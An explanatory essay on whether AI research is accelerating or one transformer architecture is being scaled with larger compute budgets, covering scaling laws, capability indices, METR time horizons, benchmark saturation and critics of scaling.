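# Is AI research accelerating, or is one architecture being scaled to larger budgets?

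## The question and the concepts it needs

Since about 2020, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have written fluent text and working computer programs, solved competition mathematics, predicted the shapes of proteins and drawn pictures from written descriptions. People who work in the field disagree about whether these advances mean that AI research is speeding up.

In 2022, a first-year doctoral student writing as phdead described both sides of the question in *We Have Achieved Noob Gains in AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. ("Noob gains" are a beginner weightlifter's quick early gains in strength, which cannot be repeated later.) The student granted that research as a whole seems to be accelerating exponentially. But innovation looked stalled to someone working on it day to day, except that researchers were adding more computation to each problem.

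People who hold the acceleration view take the run of milestones as a sign that AI research itself is getting faster. They think more researchers with more money and better tools are producing better methods at a rising rate, and that AI systems have recently begun to do part of the research. On this view, successes in fields as different as protein structure and programming are the visible results of faster research.

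People who hold the scaling-only view think that recent results come from larger budgets and wider application of existing methods. Companies took one design, the transformer, trained ever larger versions on ever more data, and extended it from text to other domains. People who hold this view may still find the systems astonishing, but they think that fundamental advances, meaning new methods or principles that change what a machine can learn or how efficiently it learns, have slowed down.

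### How the systems learn

Nearly all these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a stretch of text into an output such as a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are its parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them by showing the network an example, measuring how wrong its output is, changing every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

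The loss measures a model's error, so lower is better. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the probability was one tenth.

Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. For transformers, a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per training token, so a small model with one billion parameters trained on twenty billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Inference compute, which is counted separately, is what the finished model uses each time it produces an answer.

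Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge, general body of text, which teaches it grammar and facts, among other things. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, partly through imitation of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward when an attempt succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, are trained through reinforcement learning to work through long intermediate steps before answering.

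Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory of everything so far. At each word, it calculates how much of the old state to erase, how much of the new word to write in, and how much to pass on as output. This design has two drawbacks. The state after word 500 depends on the state after word 499, so the computer has to take the steps in order, and a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once sits mostly idle. Also, anything the network needs from the opening sentence has to survive hundreds of changes to the state.

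Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, replacing the running memory with an operation called attention. For every position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process one position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each position it is allowed to use, which gives a score for each pair. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. In the sentence "The bridge that both towns paid for has closed", the network can give "bridge" most of the weight when it processes "has", six words later, without going through the words in between.

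Within a layer, the computer can calculate the result at each position without first calculating the results at other positions. The whole text is available during training, so it can process all positions at the same time with a handful of very large matrix multiplications. Graphics chips, which manufacturers first designed to compute many pixels at once, are very good at this. When the finished model writes, it still produces one token at a time. Another drawback of the design is that the number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 positions has a million pairs and one of 10,000 has a hundred million.

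### What more compute buys, and what a better method buys

Once it was practical to put far more compute into a single model, developers wanted to know in advance how much the extra compute would help. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute. An invented example is L = 3.0 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.0458), where L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. Under this formula, the loss falls by 10% whenever training compute rises tenfold.

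| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 1 in 20 |
| 10²¹ | 2.70 | 1 in 15 |
| 10²² | 2.43 | 1 in 11 |
| 10²³ | 2.19 | 1 in 9 |

The improvement is regular, but each further 10% takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The laws that researchers fit to real models often include a minimum loss above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

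A better method gets more out of the same compute. Suppose the old method needs 10 units of training compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 5. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10 / 5 = 2. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI calls this quantity the "compute efficiency gain" in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) and uses it to define effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain. Ten units with the new method achieve as much as twenty with the old. Under the invented law above, a gain of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP would lower the loss from 3.00 to about 2.91, as doubling the compute would.

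"Algorithmic progress" usually means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho thinks the term is a bit of a misnomer, because cleaner or better-chosen training data can also reduce the compute needed, and many estimates count gains from both data and algorithms. Measuring progress this way also assumes that a method gives the same gain at every compute budget, which is not always true.

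Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, causes a different problem. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. This counts as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation lets a developer reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but it does not let the developer reach a higher one with the largest compute budget it has already used.

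### Measuring what a model can do

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people usually want to know how well it can do other things. Benchmarks test this with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Models soon score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates good models from better ones, and it is then called "saturated". High scores can also mislead. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models had passed human scores on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

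Since each benchmark covers a narrow range of ability and only a few years, researchers have tried to combine many of them into one long scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for doing this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of this type, assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, using the values that best fit the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models' scores link the tests.

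METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the human completion time at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. This time is the model's 50% time horizon.

### Four meanings of progress, and two of speed

"Progress" in AI can mean higher capability, meaning that the best model does things no earlier model could. It can mean greater application breadth, where people successfully apply an existing method to more kinds of problems. It can also mean greater efficiency, where the same performance takes less compute, or it can mean new methods. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is accelerating comes from people answering a claim about one of these with evidence about another. When commenters on the 2022 post objected that progress had plainly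 not slowed, phdead replied, "I meant progress of research innovations", and agreed that the applications would do the world a lot of good.

The four can change independently. If a company trains last year's design with ten times the compute, capability rises while efficiency and methods stay the same. If a laboratory adapts that design to a scientific problem nobody had tried it on, breadth rises. Careful filtering of training data raises efficiency, though few people would call it a new principle of learning. And a new method can do worse than the old one on small budgets, so methods may advance for a while without improving results on any benchmark.

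Most headline figures measure capability. In November 2026, for example, METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's researchers have more new ideas in a year than they used to.

Progress is accelerating only if its rate is rising. An index that goes up by 15 points every year may show very fast progress, but it doesn't show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, which is an acceleration. The speed may have risen once and then held steady, or it may still be rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of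 curve to earlier results and checked which best predicted later ones. Three of its four measures showed a speed-up, and on those three the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The line for reasoning models starts with a jump and then climbs roughly two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep steepening also predicted well, so the data do not settle whether the speed rose once or is still rising.

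Acceleration is harder to define when growth is exponential. Suppose the compute needed for some task falls to a third each year. The cumulative gain is then 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three. The gain rises by more each year, but the yearly factor stays at 3, so the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Epoch's analysts take the logarithm of time horizons before they test for acceleration, so they count steady doubling as constant speed. In this stricter sense, growth accelerates only if the factor itself rises. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this pattern in the combined revenue of leading AI companies. Revenue looked roughly straight on a logarithmic chart, but it grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and, annualised, 8 in the first part of 2026.

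Unlike revenue, capability has no agreed unit, and Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that this undermines most claims about how fast it is growing. The same models follow a fairly straight line on the ECI and a steep exponential in time horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes were the true unit of capability, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the dawn of computing to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion, but nothing in the data requires a logarithmic scale. Lewis also suspects that part of the bend in 2024 comes from the tests, because many newer benchmarks focus on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest,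 and separate good models from weaker ones more sharply than older benchmarks did.

The objection weakens any claim about acceleration based directly on an index, but it matters little for rankings, since a model that scores higher across many tests is probably the better one. It also applies less to efficiency, because calculating a compute-equivalent gain only requires judging that two models perform equally well and dividing one amount of compute by the other. Compute is measured in FLOP, a proper unit with a true zero, though the result can still depend on which test is used. New methods have no such unit. Papers can be counted, but researchers have not agreed on which of the ideas in them are fundamental advances.

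## The case that AI research is accelerating

People who think AI research is accelerating usually point first to how quickly results now follow one another. In January 2025 the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter withdrew a June 2024 prediction that the next generation of language models would disappoint. In about a year, models had gone from barely beating chance on doctoral-level science questions to beating experts. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, had risen from 4.4% to about 72%. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but announced its reasoning model o3 only about three and a half months after the model before it.

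Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one International AI Safety Report a year was no longer enough, and published an update after nine months. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than a hundred fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

People who think AI research is accelerating also point to progress across different fields. Protein structure prediction, programming and competition mathematics have little in common, so they argue it would be odd if AI had started improving at all of them at once for unrelated reasons. They also point out that AI systems now beat tests within months of release, even when experts designed those tests to stay difficult for years.

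This argument has two steps. If milestones arrive at a rising rate, capability growth must be speeding up. If capability growth is speeding up, researchers must be finding better methods at a rising rate. There is direct evidence on capability growth that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, so it makes sense to look at that before testing the argument.

### Two measures of capability

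Epoch scaled its Capabilities Index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rises from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Globaia, a website that redraws data from Epoch and METR, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader in November 2026, with a score of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after about fifteen months, or roughly 19 points a year, compared with the 15 points a year that Epoch had found since April 2024. Part of the latest rise came from a single jump in November, so the rate may look lower again if the top score doesn't rise for a few months.

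The slower rate before April 2024 is less certain than the faster rate after it. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a range of 114.6 to 132.7 and advises caution with any score from before 2023. The date of the change is also uncertain, because Epoch's research on detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* notes that real accelerations might be more continuous.

Epoch AI compared four measures of AI progress and found that progress accelerated on three. On the fourth, an index built on WeirdML V2, it followed a straight line. In WeirdML V2, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Progress there may not have accelerated because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. However, there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard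 to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones automatically during training.

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an AI model can manage, judged by how long the task takes people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

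*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. Using data up to April 2026, Globaia estimates that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year.

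METR has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. The enlarged set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the older set, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of the margin of error was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Globaia puts the frontier at about 17 hours. This set of tasks couldn't show whether the next model can do 40-hour tasks, so the chart is a poor guide to whether the doubling has continued.

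There is also a dispute about what the horizon measures. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care put into the tasks but called the premise flawed, because it treats the hours an expert needs as a measure of difficulty for machines. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer software. It found similar exponential growth there, but the horizons differed greatly between areas.

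In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. The time horizons on real research work were far shorter than those on the chart. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That trend covers only a few months at one company, but it is a reason to apply METR's doubling time only to well-specified tasks and to expect slower improvement on messier work.

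### One company from the inside

The largest reported speed-up is a factor of 1.9, with a statistical margin of 1.5 to 2.8, from METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026. Globaia reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne explains that this version is built mostly on internal tests and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR also drew on interviews and other internal data, and judges overall that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise its researchers.

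The size of the speed-up depends on which models are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. But according to Globaia, the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 if METR adds other companies' models to the trend. METR has two possible explanations for that figure. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth for the field. Or the rivals' older models may have been better tuned to these particular tests, in which case 1.4 is too low.

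METR gives other reasons for doubt, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the Mythos jump, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to independent evaluations.

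Outsiders can't settle these points and have to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". The report is still better evidence than a company's word about itself, since METR's staff saw the internal scores, but it covers only one company.

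### How long hard tests last

FrontierMath Tier 4, released in July 2025, is Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on it. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch had corrected some of the problems by then, so the early and late scores may not be strictly comparable, but those corrections are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

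The ARC Prize organisation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The test consists of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, matching earlier top scores. Models therefore reached scores near 90% well under a year and a half after the test's release.

Short lives like these look like acceleration, but a test can have a short life while capability grows at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose a model's score on a test follows the S-shaped curve that Epoch's index uses:

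score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's steepness. For the score to go from 10% to 90%, capability has to rise by 2 ln 9 / a, or about 4.4 / a. If a is 0.2, that is 22 points, and at a steady 15 points a year the test lasts about eighteen months. If a is 0.4, it is 11 points and the test lasts about nine months. The models improve at the same rate in both cases, but the second test's questions span a narrower range of difficulty. Gregory Lewis suspects that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. If he is right, they would last less time for the same reason.

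Developers can also train for a test once they know its format. On ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning, but Anthropic developed the model after the format was public. On Witness, a private set of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in one game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. These results suggest that the jump from 7.8% to 30.2% overstates the general gain, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained for the benchmark.

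### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody can train a model on an answer that does not exist yet. The Decoder reported that in 2026 an OpenAI model and Claude Mythos each solved a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it does not say who checked the proofs. The FrontierMath scores have firmer support, because Epoch ran those tests itself.

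A much larger claim followed in November. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

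Lean removes the usual worry that a long argument hides a gap. People still have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof adds no assumptions. Zvi's report does not settle either point, so for now the result is best treated as a claim by those who produced it. If it holds up, it would be one of the most famous results in mathematics and very strong evidence of AI capability, but by itself it would be little evidence of how fast AI researchers are producing new methods.

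### From milestones to the pace of research

A cluster of milestones does not by itself show that capability is growing faster. Imagine five tests with difficulties of 150, 151, 152, 153 and 154, and a sixth at 165. If the best model improves by a steady 15 points a year, it reaches half marks on the first five within about three months, and on the sixth almost nine months later. Anyone writing in the third month would see a burst of breakthroughs. Real tests probably cluster like this, because designers tend to aim just beyond what current models can do, or at the level of a human expert.

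People also choose their milestones after the fact. A list of what AI achieved this year leaves out what it failed to achieve. For instance, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July that uses a complex board game to see whether models learn from experience, and found that the models struggled. Few lists will include this test until a model does well on it. The Riemann hypothesis is a useful exception, because mathematicians singled it out long before anyone thought of giving it to a computer.

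Several firsts may also be one achievement in different settings. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argued this in 2023 about handwriting recognition, reading comprehension, bar exams and code generation. A qualified person could do any of these tasks in a few minutes, without context and without going back over the work, so success at all of them was "just multiple examples of the same thing". It did not show that models would succeed at a different kind of task. Models now complete many of METR's longer tasks, which involve hours of trying, failing and correcting. But a count of firsts can still overstate the number of new methods, because a single training method may make twenty tasks possible.

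Even a list of real and separate discoveries can mislead, because discoveries can come faster while knowledge grows more slowly. In an invented example from an online discussion of AI timelines, discoveries arrive at times 1, 3/2, 11/6 and 25/12, and add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 units of knowledge.

| Time of discovery | Wait since the last one | Knowledge added | Knowledge per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
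| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 25/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The wait between discoveries keeps getting shorter, so a count of discoveries shows acceleration. But each discovery is half the size of the one before, and by the fourth the field is gaining knowledge at half its original rate. If the pattern continues forever, discoveries keep coming faster but total knowledge never reaches 2 units. The number of breakthroughs also depends on the cut-off for what counts as one. If the cut-off is 1/16 of a unit, the fifth discovery qualifies and the sixth does not, so breakthroughs seem to speed up and then stop. Lowering it to 1/32 would include the sixth and extend the apparent acceleration.

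GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, and that the jumps now come faster but are smaller. At 15 points a year, a new leader every seven weeks means a typical gain of about 2 points. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro is almost 7 points wide, so many of these records are too close to the previous one to be sure of, which makes counting records a poor way to measure progress.

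In the invented example, a chart of total knowledge would flatten out. But the best score on Epoch's index, which reflects the size of the jumps as well as their number, has climbed more steeply since 2024. The example is therefore a good objection to counting milestones but a weak one to the claim that capability is growing faster. It is a stronger objection to the claim that research is accelerating, because nobody has an index that adds up the size of new ideas.

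The case for acceleration also has to link faster growth in capability to faster research. Proponents argue that such a broad and sustained rise is hard to explain without better methods. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia. If each fivefold increase added the same number of points to the index, the index would rise in a straight line even without new ideas. An upward bend would then mean that compute growth had sped up, the tests had changed, or researchers had found ways to get more from the same compute. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the gains of 2025 came "largely without the need for larger training runs", and took this as a sign that more clever techniques remain to be found. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic.

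This is a good reason to think that methods improved, but a weaker one to think that their improvement is accelerating. The 2024 speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch's analysts point out that, within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning and models began to write out their reasoning and use more inference compute. One successful approach, applied repeatedly with growing budgets, could have raised scores in every field where a computer can check the answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 figures, interprets the faster doubling this way and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow so quickly.

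METR's researchers guess that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, which favours the acceleration view. Their guess carries substantial uncertainty, and the public cannot examine most of the evidence. Globaia also reports that three writers at the publication Scheme object that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a continuing, self-reinforcing process does.

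The trends show that AI capability has grown faster since 2024 than in the years before, at least on well-specified tasks and most clearly in programming and mathematics, but they don't show why. The cause could be researchers developing new methods at an increasing rate, or one good method and the money to keep extending it.

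## The case that fundamental advances have stalled

The doctoral student who wrote the 2022 post thought companies had mostly learned to apply one kind of model to many problems and had then made it very large. The examples were AlphaFold for predicting protein structures, DALL-E 2 for generating images, AlphaStar for playing the strategy game StarCraft, and the language model Chinchilla. The student described each as having a large transformer at its core, which is open to dispute. AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2 were mostly larger versions of systems that had attracted far less attention. The student thought the hard part was working out how to use a transformer on each problem, and that the public noticed only when a company scaled up the solution.

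Better hardware was the main reason this had become possible. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, whose design was about 25 years old, won a well-known image recognition contest and set off the current boom. Chips had become almost a thousand times faster since the design was invented. The student guessed that, counting better memory and networking too, AlexNet's graphics chips were a million times better for this kind of network than anything the design's inventors had. Nvidia then began to tune its chips for neural networks. Software also improved, and libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch let people train a network without handling the linear algebra or the hardware themselves.

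Three methods allowed researchers to put all this computing power into a single model. The first was the transformer, which keeps graphics chips busy. The second was pipeline parallelism, which splits a model across chips. Each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. Engineers can't give every chip its own copy of a large model and a share of the data, because training takes far more memory than the model itself occupies, and one chip doesn't have enough. The third was self-supervised learning, which makes exercises out of raw data. For example, the computer hides some words in a sentence and trains the network to guess them, so nobody has to write the questions or the answers.

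All three methods date from 2018 or earlier, although self-supervised learning overtook training on labelled pictures only in 2020. The student thought researchers had since applied the same methods to more problems while the conditions for further growth got worse. Chips no longer doubled in speed every two years, data was running short, and the largest training runs cost about ten million dollars, close to the most that companies would spend on services that earned them nothing. Software was still getting easier to use, but hard-to-use software had held back very little research. The student therefore expected many advances in less-studied applications, slower growth in the most-studied areas and no overall acceleration.

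In the comments, Gwern, an essayist who writes about scaling, restated the argument as the one-time use of a "compute overhang", a surplus of cheap computing power that builds up before anyone knows how to put it into one model. In this account, relatively small innovations such as the transformer made the surplus usable, and companies spent heavily to use it. Once it was gone, progress would again be limited by research ideas, which would arrive unpredictably. Work on fundamentals might even have slowed in the meantime, because everyone was busy with the easy results. The student called this summary "spot on" and added that thirty years of faster chips had helped build the surplus.

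A surplus like this allows growth that cannot last. If chips double in speed every two years, a thousandfold increase in compute at the same price takes twenty years. A company can get the same increase at once by spending a thousand times as much, but few companies could afford to do that twice. Gwern did not hold this view himself. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, published the same year, Gwern (2022) judged that his prediction of large gains from scaling had held up in the two years since GPT-3.

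### Earlier versions of the argument

James Somers had made a similar case five years before, in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). The trick was backpropagation, which works back through a network's layers from its error, calculating how much each connection contributed so that training can correct them all. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed in 1986 that it could train networks with many layers, but computers weren't fast enough to make good use of it for another 26 years. Somers thought recent progress was more engineering than science. He wrote that AI might be heading for a plateau if researchers had got nearly all they could out of backpropagation. Hinton himself complained that most conference papers offered minor variations on current methods and did not address their weaknesses.

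Progress did not plateau. Google researchers had published the transformer about three months before the article appeared, and developers still train transformers with backpropagation. Somers was right that the field depended on one old technique, but that turned out to be a poor reason to expect progress to stop soon.

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months, a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays Go. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford this growth. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to offset the growth in compute. He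 assumed a private company could spend at most about $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. Private spending would reach that limit, 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, in about three and a half to four and a half years. A government willing to spend 1% of US economic output could continue for five or six years, and much cheaper specialised chips might add a few more.

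If the trend had continued, private companies would have been close to Carey's limit by 2022. The student estimated that the largest runs that year cost about $10 million, the same as Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that companies stopped following the trend long before they ran out of money.

OpenAI's staff had presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in 2019, Garfinkel pointed out that it could just as easily be bad news. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase had achieved less than they thought. Suppose AI improved by 12 points in six years. Someone who believes that compute doubled every two years would think each of the three doublings added 4 points. But a 300,000-fold increase is about eighteen doublings, so each added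 only two-thirds of a point. If compute then went back to doubling every two years, progress would fall from 2 points a year to a third of a point.

Compute growth has slowed, from roughly tenfold a year in OpenAI's data to about fivefold a year since 2020 on Globaia's figures. That is still far faster than cheaper chips alone would allow, so the main cause of the sharp slowdown in Garfinkel's argument has not occurred. Garfinkel also noted that the data covered only the best-funded projects and would be less relevant if progress depended on how much compute a typical talented researcher has.

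The idea was common by 2022. That year *AI and Compute*, a policy paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opened with the observation that the newest leading model often involved a larger network and more powerful computers but no conceptual advance.

### Who holds the view now

Current critics of scaling disagree about what has reached its limits. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, sees the problem as deep learning itself, meaning any method that trains neural networks with many layers. In early 2018, he asked in *Deep Learning* whether the approach was nearing a wall, and quoted François Chollet of Google as saying that vision and speech had already reached diminishing returns. He listed ten hurdles, including the need for huge amounts of data and the failure to generalise, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against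 Deep-Learning Hype* (2018).

Around 2022, Marcus added that the world might not have enough compute for scaling to go much further. He cited an estimate, from a manuscript he was contributing to, that scaling up to master one large benchmark would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. No training run since has needed nearly that much. His other objection, that some important tasks might not improve with scale at all, has held up better because it does not depend on one estimate.

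Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, objects more narrowly to the belief that larger language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 position paper he proposed machines that learn to predict how the world around them changes and use those predictions to plan. He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs. Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026) mentions the move in a list of prominent researchers who doubt the usual assumptions about scaling.

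Llion Jones helped invent the transformer and later co-founded the Japanese company Sakana AI. At a TED AI conference in October 2025, he said he was sick of transformers and meant to spend much less time on them. He mainly complained that so many researchers now work on the same design, under such pressure to publish before their rivals, that they choose safe variations and explore too little. Of these critics, he comes closest to the student's claim that innovation has stalled for the people doing the research.

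Sara Hooker, who worked at Google and led research at the Canadian company Cohere, thinks the transformer has reached its limit. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. By February 2026, she had concluded that "scaling laws are broken now" because developers could no longer get gains by scaling up the transformer (The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, 2026). She does not think reinforcement learning is a dead end, and she expects the next improvements to come from how models interact with the world and learn from it.

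Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. In two of her examples, cited in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. These results show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but the savings in compute are smaller than the difference in size suggests, because compute also depends on how much text a model reads in training. A model one-twentieth the size of its rival, trained on four times as much text, uses a fifth of the compute.

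"Broken" is also an overstatement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relationship between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it. This suggests that the predicted gains may no longer be worth their price, which is a weaker but better-supported claim than Hooker's. Models have also improved a great deal since she spoke, but outsiders can't tell whether larger transformers or better training caused the improvement, because the leading companies don't publish the size of their models.

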